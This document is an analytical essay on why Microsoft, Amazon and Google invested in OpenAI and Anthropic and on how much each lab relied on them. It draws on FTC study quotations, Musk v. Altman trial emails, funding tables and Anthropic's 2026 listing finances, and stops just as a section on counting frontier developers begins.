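One cloud company listed the lab's large spending commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. At least one company had said publicly that separate teams decided on the investment and the cloud contract, but the staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the two as linked. Even a cloud monopolist might have wanted a lab's spending commitment, so that reason alone is not evidence of rivalry.

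One company expected to recover its spending on equipment even if the lab defaulted, because it could rent the machines to other customers or use them itself. A pension fund would have no machines to reuse. This difference has nothing to do with rivalry, and it helps to explain why a cloud company might take a risk that financial investors would not. The company's expectation also suggests that it did not need the lab to fill its data centres, and so got little or no discount on its shares in the lab.

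Other documents concern the cloud companies' own models. One company called its partnership a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. Such a deal can add a frontier lab, because the company still intends to build a frontier model of its own. Executives at one company agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI after investing in a lab. If a company cuts back its own work after such an investment, the deal may only have replaced one frontier developer with another, unless the company's own model would have failed anyway.

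The documents also suggest that some companies feared being left behind. One cloud company wrote that if it waited for its own models to mature, it risked having no part in developing the technology behind AI applications. At least one wanted to make sure that a major lab did not train only on a competitor's chips, though this is evidence of rivalry between clouds only if the competitor was Amazon or Google, not Nvidia. A cloud company also described its partnership as a "crystal ball" that showed what computing AI would need in the future, and expected this knowledge to help it "compete and win" against a competitor whose name the staff blacked out.

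Competition was clearly one of the reasons, but the published passages do not show how much it mattered. A company could cite a rival's chips when arguing for a deal it would have made for the spending commitment alone.

The study has less on whether the labs needed the money. The staff wrote that cloud companies were "by far the largest" source of money and computing for OpenAI and Anthropic, though not the only one. So it is hard to imagine the two labs growing as they did without any cloud company, but another investor might have stepped in if the largest one had withdrawn.

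### Start-ups that could not get chips

In 2023, one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing and couldn't commit to long contracts. An internal document also included a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of the scarce chips, and the phrase "hoarding behavior". The staff did not know whether start-ups' access had improved since then.

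Large customers clearly got chips that smaller ones wanted, but the documents contain no example of a start-up that would have reached the frontier with those chips. A start-up that rents chips for a few weeks to adapt an existing model is not close to competing with OpenAI. Frontier labs also start small, though, and OpenAI itself began with heavily discounted computing.

The FTC announced that all five commissioners had voted to let the staff publish the study. Lina Khan said it showed how such partnerships can create lock-in and "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs". Two commissioners objected to the chapter on possible effects, which includes the passages about start-ups. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called the chapter speculation and argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions. He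 advised readers to skip it or read it with "tremendous skepticism". But he shared some of Khan's concern. He thought AI might be the biggest challenge yet to Big Tech's dominance, and he wanted the FTC to make sure that the large companies did not blunt that challenge by controlling AI developers.

In her *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (2025), Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined his objection but valued the new detail about how the partnerships work. She suggested that a future study might examine whether contracts between such companies restrict free speech.

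Their dissent hardly weakens the evidence about motive. Most of that evidence comes from the chapter on deal terms, which neither commissioner disputed. The passages about start-ups are in the disputed chapter, but they quote what cloud companies wrote about their own customers, whereas Ferguson objected to the staff's predictions.

### Microsoft's doubts about OpenAI, 2015 to 2018

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft, and a federal court in Oakland heard the case in spring 2026. Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity", according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, so his lawyers looked for documents about money and Microsoft's influence. GeekWire, which went through more than 200 of the documents before the trial, called them a partial record selected to support his claims. During the trial, *Pretrial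 Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026) required the lawyers to publish every exhibit once the court admitted it, but the order did not cover papers that neither side offered. Neither side had much reason to explain what Amazon wanted.

Amazon was OpenAI's first cloud provider, giving it $50 million of computing for $10 million. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, noticed within hours of OpenAI's launch in December 2015 and wrote to his team, "AWS seems to have sneaked in there", referring to Amazon's cloud business. When the contract came up for renewal in 2016, Altman complained to Musk that Amazon was being difficult about terms, "especially on marketing commits". This complaint is the most direct evidence in the GeekWire documents of what Amazon wanted from OpenAI, and it suggests that Amazon wanted publicity. However, it gives only OpenAI's side of the negotiation, at a time when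 OpenAI was about to leave Amazon.

Microsoft won the contract. OpenAI paid it $10 million for $60 million of computing, according to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026). In a slide deck from August 2016, Microsoft presented the deal as a chance to win a well-known customer for Azure, and predicted a "halo effect" for Azure's new AI chips and a new audience of developers and start-ups. Two cloud providers were already competing for OpenAI six years before ChatGPT, though the subsidy was only about $50 million.

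In August 2017 Altman asked Microsoft for far more computing, to train a system that could beat professional players at the video game Dota 2. He estimated that this would take about $300 million of computing at Azure's list prices, most of which OpenAI could not pay for. Jason Zander, a Microsoft executive, thought a deal would build momentum for Azure but refused to "take a complete bath" on it. Nadella could not tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no sign of an immediate breakthrough.

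The same executives were afraid of losing OpenAI to Amazon. In the email thread that Sherwood News reports, Zander's "worst case scenario" was that OpenAI would leave for Amazon, criticise Microsoft, and then share some big innovation with the competition. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, shared this worry, but he was not sure OpenAI's goodwill alone was worth the price. Microsoft declined, and OpenAI took the Dota project to Google.

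Microsoft wanted to keep OpenAI from Amazon, as Sherwood News' headline says, but it still turned the larger deal down. In 2016 it had been willing to give away $50 million of computing to win OpenAI. A year later it would not give away several times as much to keep the lab happy. Microsoft would give up only a modest amount to keep OpenAI from a rival cloud, at least while the lab was known mainly for playing video games.

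### Why Microsoft changed its mind in 2019

*Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019) is an email exchange from a month before Microsoft first invested in OpenAI. Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Nadella, its chief executive, and Bill Gates, its co-founder, that he had been wrong to dismiss the AI work of Google and OpenAI as a contest in playing games. He had looked into the gap between Google and Microsoft in training models and "got very, very worried". The emails came out in the US government's antitrust case against Google, according to *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024).

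Scott's example was BERT, a Google language model with 340 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Microsoft needed about six months to copy the largest version because its computers were not up to the task. Google had already had the model for at least six months when Microsoft started, so it had a year to put BERT into products and move on to larger models. Microsoft tracked how well search engines answered questions, and models like BERT had just raised one of Google's scores by 10 percentage points. Scott also found Gmail's sentence completion "scarily good". He thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

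Nadella forwarded Scott's email to Amy Hood, the finance chief, to explain "why I want us to do this". His wording implies that he already favoured the deal, although Confino writes that the exchange kick-started Microsoft's investment in AI. GeekWire describes an internal OpenAI memo from the same month that already set out the approval rights that came with Microsoft's money. Scott's email therefore helped to justify the investment more than it prompted it.

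The email is strong evidence that Microsoft acted out of fear of Google, but weaker evidence that the two were competing over cloud customers. The published parts are about search, email and the ability to train models, and do not mention Amazon or lost Azure business. Microsoft would have had to worry about Google's search engine even if it had been the world's only cloud provider. The redactions may matter, because two of the four pages are entirely blank and hardly any of the published text is about OpenAI, even though the subject line is "Thoughts on OpenAI".

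Hood did care about cloud income. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, and she wrote in July 2019 that if it succeeded, Microsoft's real money would come from Azure revenue. Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI instead. Nadella testified that he and Scott chose OpenAI because they found its work on large language models more promising than the alternatives. If Gates had won the argument, Microsoft might have become a frontier developer itself.

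OpenAI's offer had also changed. In 2018 it was a non-profit asking for cheap computing. After Microsoft turned it down, the "cash-strapped" lab set up a for-profit subsidiary to attract investors, according to TechCentral.ie. In 2019 Microsoft could get a share of the profits, a licence to the technology and an exclusive cloud contract. Those terms alone might explain why Microsoft paid $1 billion after refusing a smaller sum.

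### The larger investment of January 2023

By April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, Microsoft was preparing to put another $10 billion into OpenAI. Nadella wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, according to GeekWire. He feared that Microsoft's own partner would outgrow it, as Microsoft had outgrown IBM after supplying the operating system for IBM's personal computer.

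Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI. Backing OpenAI meant taking scarce computing away from Microsoft's own AI teams. The "double-spend" document describes the same trade-off, although the FTC did not say which company it came from. Nadella's testimony supports the view that some of the money for OpenAI might otherwise have gone to a Microsoft lab.

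He also described OpenAI as a lab that no one else had been willing to fund. That testimony helped his company, which was on trial for exploiting a charity, and it was not quite right. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's first $1 billion was 85% of what OpenAI's limited partners had contributed, so others had put in roughly $180 million. But at Azure's list prices, that would have paid for less computing than the Dota project alone used. His claim is fair if it means that nobody else was offering close to the sum OpenAI wanted.

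Microsoft also behaved like an ordinary investor. Altman told his staff that Nadella and Scott wanted $100 million in revenue before the next investment. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a $92 billion return on a cumulative investment of $13 billion. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) treats this as a target. However, the FTC staff cite reports that $92 billion was also the cap on Microsoft's profits from OpenAI, so the memo may have described the most that Microsoft could earn. Either way, a sevenfold return would attract even an investor without a cloud business.

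After investing in OpenAI, Microsoft was anxious to keep it away from competitors. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Nadella offered to hire him and his colleagues. He later testified that the worst outcome would have been for them to "go to our competition". He also objected to two candidates for the new board because of their ties to competitors. One had run Google's cloud business and the other had been a director of Amazon.

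### Motives and the order of the deals

If the cloud companies invested because of each other, their decisions should follow their rivals' moves.

| Decision | What rivals had done | Evidence of motive |
|---|---|---|
| 2016: Microsoft gives OpenAI cheap computing | Amazon was already OpenAI's cloud | Slide deck about winning a well-known customer |
| 2017–18: Microsoft refuses a larger deal | Amazon was a likely alternative | Fear of losing OpenAI to Amazon, but too high a price |
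| July 2019: Microsoft invests $1bn in OpenAI | Google was ahead in language models | Scott's email; Hood on Azure revenue |
| Late 2022: Google invests in Anthropic | Microsoft had an exclusive deal with OpenAI | No documents that name Google |
| January 2023: Microsoft reportedly invests $10bn in OpenAI | Google had just bought its stake in Anthropic | Nadella's IBM email, written before Google's purchase |
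| September 2023: Amazon invests in Anthropic | Microsoft had renewed its exclusive deal | No documents that name Amazon |
| October 2023: Google invests again in Anthropic | Amazon had invested five weeks earlier | No documents that name Google |

Microsoft's decisions do not closely follow the order of its rivals' deals. It turned OpenAI down when Amazon was the likely alternative, and invested when Google's research had pulled ahead. It planned its 2023 investment before ChatGPT was released and before Google bought Anthropic shares, so neither can have been the original reason.

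Amazon's investment fits the rivalry explanation better. After Microsoft's large deal, OpenAI, the most prominent lab, was tied to Azure, and Amazon turned to Anthropic within eight months. Colvin and Robison reported in 2023 that none of Amazon's own models had matched GPT-4. When they asked Adam Selipsky, who ran Amazon's cloud business, whether the company was catching up, he didn't explicitly deny it and compared AI to a 10-kilometre race in which the runners had taken about three steps. Amazon's share of the cloud market had stayed between 31% and 33% for a decade, but Microsoft and Google were both gaining. The timing and the lack of a strong model suggest that Amazon feared being shut out, but they are circumstantial evidence. The only internal evidence about its reasons for backing Anthropic is in the FTC's anonymous quotations.

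Later events suggest that Microsoft's contract had been keeping Amazon from its first choice, OpenAI. On October 28, 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it match rivals' offers for OpenAI's new computing contracts. Six days later OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. OpenAI and Amazon could hardly have negotiated a contract that large in six days, so they had probably started while Microsoft still held that right.

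The documents are least helpful for explaining the largest investments. The FTC's evidence ends in September 2024, and about $124 billion of the roughly $140 billion in promised investment came later. The trial documents continue into 2025 but concern Microsoft and OpenAI. A motive that Scott or Nadella wrote down when OpenAI had little revenue may not explain why Amazon promised the company $50 billion in 2026.

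### Did Google need a partner?

Microsoft and Amazon each lacked a leading model of their own when they invested, but Google had one. It had bought the AI lab DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's successor builds the Gemini models. Google was also the company whose progress had alarmed Scott. Google is therefore unlikely to have described a partnership as a bridge to a competitive model, or to have regarded its own AI work as double spending.

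By January 2025 Google had reportedly invested or promised $2.55 billion, compared with Amazon's $8 billion and Microsoft's $13.75 billion. But Google also had a much smaller cloud business. Based on the market shares that Colvin and Robison give for 2023, Google and Amazon had each committed about $250 million for every percentage point of the cloud market, and Microsoft about $600 million. Relative to its cloud business, Google had committed about as much as Amazon, which had no leading model, so Google's lower total is weak evidence that a company with its own frontier model has less need of a partner.

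Other reasons in the FTC study fit Google better, including the spending commitment and the wish to stop a lab from training only on a competitor's chips. One cloud company wrote that its association with a lab had attracted customers who wanted to train large language models. Google would have gained from such customers because it rents out its own TPU chips. Its work for OpenAI on the Dota project suggests that it wanted labs as customers well before it invested in one.

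Google was already developing Gemini, so it does not fit the idea that each cloud company needed a partner to have a good model to sell. Rivalry could still have influenced its second investment in Anthropic. The lab had reportedly promised to spend more than $3 billion on Google's cloud, but Amazon had just become Anthropic's primary provider, and Google stood to lose one of its largest AI customers.

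## Financial records: how much of the labs' money came from cloud companies

Microsoft's emails and the FTC's study help explain why cloud companies funded the labs, but not whether the labs could have raised the money elsewhere. Funding records help answer that because they show who else was investing at the time. Amazon and Google supplied roughly 80 to 90% of the money Anthropic raised in 2023 and 2024, and Microsoft supplied about 90% of what OpenAI had raised before 2023. Both shares had fallen by 2025, when much larger financial investors arrived, and both rose again in early 2026.

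### Anthropic's funding by period

Anthropic announced two funding rounds before 2023, of $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in April 2022. About $500 million of this came from its largest backer, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022. Google had also invested $300 million by the end of 2022, which was 30% of the roughly $1 billion Anthropic had raised.

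The next two years are harder to divide up because Amazon's accounts give a single figure for a long period. EconoTimes found $8 billion of payments in those accounts between the third quarter of 2023 and the fourth quarter of 2025. Amazon finished paying its first $4 billion in March 2024, so by the end of that year it had paid between $4 billion and $8 billion. Google had paid between $500 million and $2 billion of its second investment. The other main investors were the venture capital firms that joined a $450 million round led by Spark Capital in 2023 and a round of about $750 million led by Menlo Ventures in early 2024.

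The missing payment dates make little difference to the share of the money that came from Amazon and Google. They supplied 79% ($4.5 billion of $5.7 billion) if they paid as late as possible, and 89% ($10 billion of $11.2 billion) if they paid as early as possible.

In 2025, financial investors put in $3.5 billion in March and $13 billion in September. Amazon and Google's share of that year's investment was between 4% and 27%, depending on how much they had already paid.

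GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026. In April, Google paid $10 billion and Amazon $5 billion. A $65 billion round followed in May. *Anthropic closes record $65B Series H at a $965B valuation* (2026) reports that it included $15 billion the cloud companies had already promised, $5 billion of it from Amazon. The other $10 billion was almost certainly from Google, because Google's payments before the listing add up to $23 billion only if it is included.

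| Period | Amazon and Google paid | Others paid | Share from Amazon and Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| To end of 2022 | $0.3bn | $0.7bn | 30% |
| 2023–2024 | $4.5–10bn | $1.2bn | 79–89% |
| 2025 | $0.7–6.2bn | $16.5bn | 4–27% |
| January–October 2026 | $30bn | $80bn | 27% |
| November 2026 listing | $10bn | About $107bn | 9% |

The 2026 shares leave out Microsoft, which promised up to $5 billion in November 2025. If Microsoft paid the full $5 billion before the listing, the three hyperscalers' share for January to October was 32%.

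Dependence on money from cloud companies was greatest in 2023 and 2024. It fell when financial investors arrived, but it didn't keep falling. Amazon and Google paid Anthropic about three times as much in the first ten months of 2026 as in all the years before, when Anthropic could easily raise money from others. The later payments are better evidence that the cloud companies wanted shares and computing contracts than that Anthropic needed cash.

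Published totals for Anthropic's funding differ by more than $20 billion. Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a page for buyers of private shares, gives $118 billion. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, gave $126.8 billion in June, and Mowshowitz gave $141 billion in October. Forge probably missed part of the May round, because it counts only $41.3 billion for it, and using the announced $65 billion would bring its total to $142 billion, close to Mowshowitz's figure. The sums in the table from before the November listing add up to about $139 billion.

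### Could other investors have covered Anthropic's losses?

Anthropic's operating loss doubled in 2025 to more than $8 billion. The Chinese journalist 龙 reports this in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, citing a confidential draft of the prospectus that Reuters obtained. The operating loss in 2024 was therefore about $4 billion. From its founding to the end of 2024, Anthropic raised about $1.9 billion from investors other than Amazon and Google, less than half of that year's loss.

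Anthropic could not have operated on the same scale with only the money that other investors actually provided, even if part of the loss was pay in shares, which uses no cash. It could have trained smaller models instead.

Other investors might have provided more if Anthropic had asked, but it had little reason to while Amazon and Google were offering billions. One indication of how much more was available is that FTX's bankruptcy managers sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, mostly to investment funds. That money went to FTX's creditors, but the buyers might have been willing to buy new shares from Anthropic instead. An extra $1.3 billion would have brought the total from other investors to $3.2 billion, still less than Anthropic's 2024 loss. The buyers also knew that Amazon and Google were backing Anthropic, which must have made its shares look safer.

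Mowshowitz's totals support the same conclusion. They imply that Anthropic had used up only about $10 billion of investors' money by October 2026, and Amazon and Google had invested about $11 billion before 2026. The early cloud money therefore roughly equals all the investor money Anthropic needed before its sales could cover its costs. Most of what it raised in 2026 was still unspent. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

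### OpenAI's funding by period

OpenAI's records are thinner, so estimates of each funder's share depend more on announcements and press reports. Microsoft's board memo of January 2023 gave a cumulative investment of $13 billion. If $10 billion of that was the new deal, Microsoft had committed about $3 billion before 2023. Other limited partners had contributed roughly $180 million by 2019, and OpenAI had received about $130 million in donations as a charity. Microsoft's $3 billion was therefore about 90% of the combined total.

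In October 2024 OpenAI announced a $6.6 billion round led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital. Microsoft seems to have contributed about $750 million, which would explain why the FTC put Microsoft's total investment in OpenAI at $13.75 billion. Based on the announced figures, Microsoft supplied 65% of the money OpenAI raised in 2023 and 2024.

Microsoft's share of the cash OpenAI received was smaller than its share of the money committed. In November 2023 Semafor reported that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion investment, and that much of it came as cloud computing. By September 2025 Microsoft had paid $11.6 billion of the $13 billion it had committed, according to its accounts. At least $1.4 billion was therefore still unpaid at the end of 2024, which would reduce Microsoft's share of the cash to about 60% at most.

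SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, led the $40 billion round that OpenAI announced in March 2025. It agreed to provide up to $30 billion and left the rest to other investors, including Microsoft. Even if Microsoft had supplied all of the other $10 billion, its share would have been only 25%.

| Period | Hyperscalers promised | Others promised | Hyperscalers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To end of 2022 | About $3bn | About $0.3bn | About 90% |
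| 2023–2024 | $10.75bn | $5.85bn | 65% |
| 2025 | At most $10bn | At least $30bn | At most 25% |
| February 2026 | $50bn | $60bn | 45% |

The jump in 2026 comes entirely from Amazon's $50 billion commitment, of which it paid only $15 billion at first. If Amazon has paid nothing more and SoftBank and Nvidia have paid their $60 billion in full, Amazon's share of the cash is 20%.

OpenAI depended most on cloud company money before 2023, and Anthropic in 2023 and 2024. Both peaks came before the lab had large sales, so the two timelines look more alike by stage of growth than by year. That fits the idea that a cloud company will take a risk on a lab before most financial investors will. But before 2023 OpenAI had only one cloud company backing it at a time, so a high share of funding from Microsoft is evidence that OpenAI needed the money, not that cloud companies were competing to provide it.

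### Anthropic at its listing

The table shows each hyperscaler's position when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Google's payments include the shares it bought at the listing. The two stakes are Lichtenberg's figures from the final prospectus. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) provides the yearly averages, which spread each spending commitment evenly over the contract.

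| | Paid in | Stake | Value at $83 a share | Minimum spending by Anthropic | Yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $33bn | 13.4% | $147bn | $121.3bn, April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5bn |
| Amazon | $18bn | 14.6% | $161bn | $110.0bn, May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0bn |
| Microsoft | Up to $5bn promised in 2025, plus shares at the listing | – | – | $44.9bn, November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7bn |

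At these rates, Google's sales to Anthropic would take two years to equal everything Google had invested, and Amazon's would take about 20 months. The companies would take longer to earn the money back, because they also have to pay to provide the computing.

Amazon's 14.6% stake doesn't include all the shares it can claim. Its early investments were notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and converting the remaining notes would raise its stake to 23.6%. Amazon can convert some notes at about $2.09 a share and others at about $5.05, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). At the listing price, each dollar lent through the notes that convert at $2.09 was worth about $40 in shares. If financial investors had expected a return close to that, they would have competed hard to lend to Anthropic in 2023. Evidently, they either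 thought the risk was much higher or couldn't supply the computing that Anthropic wanted with the money.

The three spending commitments add up to $276.2 billion, about 31% of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has signed for in computing and infrastructure. Anthropic therefore has many other suppliers. The hyperscalers' real share is larger, though, because the $895.4 billion leaves out a further $125 billion to $150 billion of Google's TPU capacity that Anthropic expects to buy between 2028 and 2031.

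The companies' filings do not fully match. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' own reports and found 18 financial or supply relationships, only four of which both sides named. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, an internet services company, but Akamai's name doesn't appear in the prospectus. Google's parent company calls its customer "a private company". Amazon and Anthropic also gave different values for the same notes in September 2026, $146.2 billion and $130.5 billion respectively. Estimates of the money paid into Anthropic are more reliable than either valuation, because they don't depend on judgments of what Anthropic is worth.

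### Sales through the clouds

The cloud companies also support Anthropic by selling Claude through their model marketplaces. These sales made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. Their share was 48% in the first half of 2026 but about 44% over the first nine months, so it must have been close to 40% in the third quarter. By then, Anthropic's direct sales were growing faster than its marketplace sales.

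Marketplace sales grew too late to explain how Anthropic survived 2023. Its annualised revenue was about $87 million in January 2024, so the 11% of its 2023 revenue that came from these sales was less than $10 million, compared with Amazon's first payment of $1.25 billion. Marketplace sales had reached about $2.16 billion by 2025, and in the first nine months of 2026 they came to roughly $14.6 billion, about half as much as Amazon and Google invested over the same period.

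Not all of this was extra business, since a company that buys Claude through its Amazon account might otherwise have bought it directly from Anthropic. Buying through a cloud saves the customer a new contract and security review, which probably matters most to large companies. In the draft that Reuters obtained, Anthropic says it could not easily reach so many customers alone. It has reason to say so to prospective shareholders, but it also pays the cloud companies heavily to sell Claude.

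In 2025 Amazon and Google kept about $351 million, or 16% of what they sold for Anthropic. Their fees seem to have risen steeply since. Lichtenberg cites a Bloomberg report that payments to these sales partners grew by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, when marketplace sales were about $7.8 billion. The cloud companies' share would then be more than a third of sales, unless the $2.7 billion includes other payments to them. The cloud companies also collect customers' payments and pass them on to Anthropic. At the end of 2025, Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic, up from 42% a year earlier.

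The fees also complicate comparisons with OpenAI. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and the cloud company's cut as a marketing cost. Reuters reported that OpenAI told investors this inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replied that accounting rules require it, because Anthropic sets the price and provides the service. The method affects Anthropic's reported revenue but not its profit.

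Claude is available on all three large clouds. Microsoft sells it despite its stake in OpenAI, and Google sells it despite having Gemini. If one of the three left out a popular model, its customers could buy the model from another, so rivalry probably helped Anthropic more in selling Claude than it had in borrowing money. A cloud monopolist with its own model could have demanded a much larger fee or refused to sell Claude.

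### Which other investors could have paid in 2023?

By late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had many sources of money besides the cloud companies. If those sources had been available in 2023, the claim that the labs needed the cloud companies would be much weaker.

Anthropic could raise venture capital, but the amounts were small. The two rounds led by Spark and Menlo raised a total of $1.2 billion, and Google also took part in the first. By 2026 the venture capital and investment firms Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia were leading a $65 billion round. Some of these firms already managed billions in 2023. The main change was in Anthropic's sales, which grew several hundredfold between January 2024 and May 2026.

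Sovereign wealth funds were the most plausible replacement for Amazon's money in 2023. GIC and several Gulf funds could have invested as much as Amazon did, but no fund is known to have offered Anthropic billions that year. A fund would also have had to find computing for the lab to buy when chips were scarce and the hyperscalers had many of them.

SoftBank first invested in OpenAI in the autumn of 2024, when ChatGPT was already a large business. It had money before then, so it chose not to invest in 2023. Nvidia, by contrast, could hardly have matched Microsoft's $10 billion at the start of 2023, because it had earned about $4.4 billion in its latest financial year. As AI spending grew, Nvidia was soon able to invest that much. It promised Anthropic up to $10 billion in November 2025 and bought $10 billion of shares at the listing.

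Like a hyperscaler, Nvidia wants customers for its chips. It also has a reason to keep several labs in business, because a single dominant lab would be a very powerful customer. Nvidia might therefore have funded a second frontier lab in 2024 even if the cloud companies had not been rivals. But Anthropic needed money in 2023, and Nvidia would still have needed a data centre operator to run the machines.

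Broadcom's financing came much later and on very different terms. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes a March 2026 agreement under which Anthropic can give Broadcom up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent on computing equipment. Anthropic receives no cash, but a $1 billion note replaces a $1 billion rent payment, and Anthropic owes the money later. Interest runs at 9% a year, or 13% while Anthropic is in breach, and Broadcom adds it to the debt every quarter. At 9%, the debt doubles in about eight years if Anthropic pays nothing.

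A lab with no sales could not have borrowed on these terms, because Broadcom would have had little chance of being repaid. Banks have also become willing to help. In October 2026 Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to fund a new company that will buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom will absorb losses on the $63 billion deal if Anthropic defaults (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). As with the loans for Google's TPU chips, the lenders wanted a supplier to protect them against default.

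Oracle and smaller cloud firms mostly provide capacity, not investment. Oracle's reported $300 billion agreement commits OpenAI to pay Oracle, so it helps only a lab that lenders already trust to pay. Anthropic's SpaceXAI contracts cover up to $120.5 billion of capacity. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's contract with the British firm Nscale is worth about 23 times Nscale's revenue each year. Such a small supplier has to borrow against the lab's promise to pay. In 2023 CoreWeave, one of the best-known specialised AI clouds, had revenue of only about $229 million, while Anthropic's reported contract with Google was worth more than $3 billion.

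Public shareholders came last. Zinner puts the total raised at Anthropic's listing at nearly $120 billion, including $26 billion from seven suppliers and about $2 billion that went to existing shareholders. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. The shares sold for $83, so public investors clearly wanted more than Anthropic had planned to offer. A company with a few million dollars of sales could not have sold shares to the public on that scale.

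| Source | Open to an unproven lab in 2023? | Large payments or commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Venture capital | Yes, but for hundreds of millions | From 2025 |
| Sovereign funds | Rich enough, but no known offer of billions | 2026 for Anthropic |
| SoftBank | Possibly, but it did not invest | 2025 for OpenAI |
| Nvidia | Only on a smaller scale at first | 2026 |
| Broadcom and bank leases | No | 2026 |
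| Oracle and smaller clouds | Capacity only, and little of it | 2025–2026 |
| Public shareholders | No | November 2026 |

Amazon and Google paid for most of the work of training and running the several generations of models that produced Anthropic's sales. Once it had those sales, Anthropic could raise more from other investors than it had ever received from the two companies. The order of the investments doesn't prove that cloud money attracted the later investors, who could see Claude's sales and might have invested regardless of who had funded the lab before.

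### Does circular financing make the labs look stronger than they are?

Critics worry that the labs' growth is partly an illusion, because the same companies invest in them, supply them and help sell their products. Rolfes lists as a risk that Amazon and Google are leading investors in Anthropic and also leading sources of its revenue. The main reply is that revenue from customers now covers most of Anthropic's spending.

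The critics were largely right about the first half of 2025. Anthropic's revenue was about $1.2 billion, and its computing costs were about twice that, or well over $2 billion, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Investors had to cover the difference, along with salaries and all other expenses, and Amazon and Google had provided much of the money.

A year later, Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing. It had $16.3 billion in revenue over six months and spent about $9 billion of it on computing, which left about $7.3 billion for other costs. A company that only passed its investors' money back to them would not have had this money left over.

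Some of the revenue comes from the hyperscalers, which use Claude in their own products. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't give the amount, but two unnamed customers each provided 12% of revenue in 2025. If both were hyperscalers and their share was the same in 2026, removing their $3.9 billion, and also the $2.7 billion increase in sales fees, would reduce the first half's revenue to $9.7 billion. Even on this harsh test, revenue would have covered the cost of computing.

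Costs grew faster than sales again in the third quarter, as computing rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58%. Anthropic had run short of capacity and bought $5 billion of computing on expensive short-term contracts. Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026) reports that an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. The loss included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

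Most of Anthropic's much larger net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 came from the rise in its own value. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the shares that Amazon could claim by converting its notes. Accounting rules treat that increase as a cost to Anthropic, which added $94.3 billion to the loss. Amazon recorded gains on the same investment. Neither Anthropic's net loss nor Amazon's gains are a good measure of whether Anthropic can pay its bills.

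The stronger objection is that Anthropic will have to pay many of its suppliers whatever happens, while most of its customers can reduce their use or leave at short notice, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. In June 2026 its customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. By November, Anthropic had signed computing and infrastructure contracts worth more than 80 times that amount, although it can cancel some of them.

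Anthropic has enough money to get through a bad year. Sean counts $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September, about twice what was due over the next 12 months. The listing added about $117 billion. A longer fall in demand would be more dangerous, because the companies that might rescue Anthropic would be in trouble at the same time. Amazon and Google would lose expected cloud revenue, their shares in Anthropic would fall in value, and Broadcom would be accepting notes as rent from a company struggling to pay.

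## Comparing labs with and without a cloud backer

Amazon and Google supplied most of Anthropic's money in 2023 and 2024, and Microsoft supplied most of OpenAI's before that. If a lab needs a cloud backer to stay at the frontier, labs without one should have fallen behind. To check this, we need a list of frontier developers, and its length depends on how we define the frontier.

### Counting the frontier developers

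The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests of language models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

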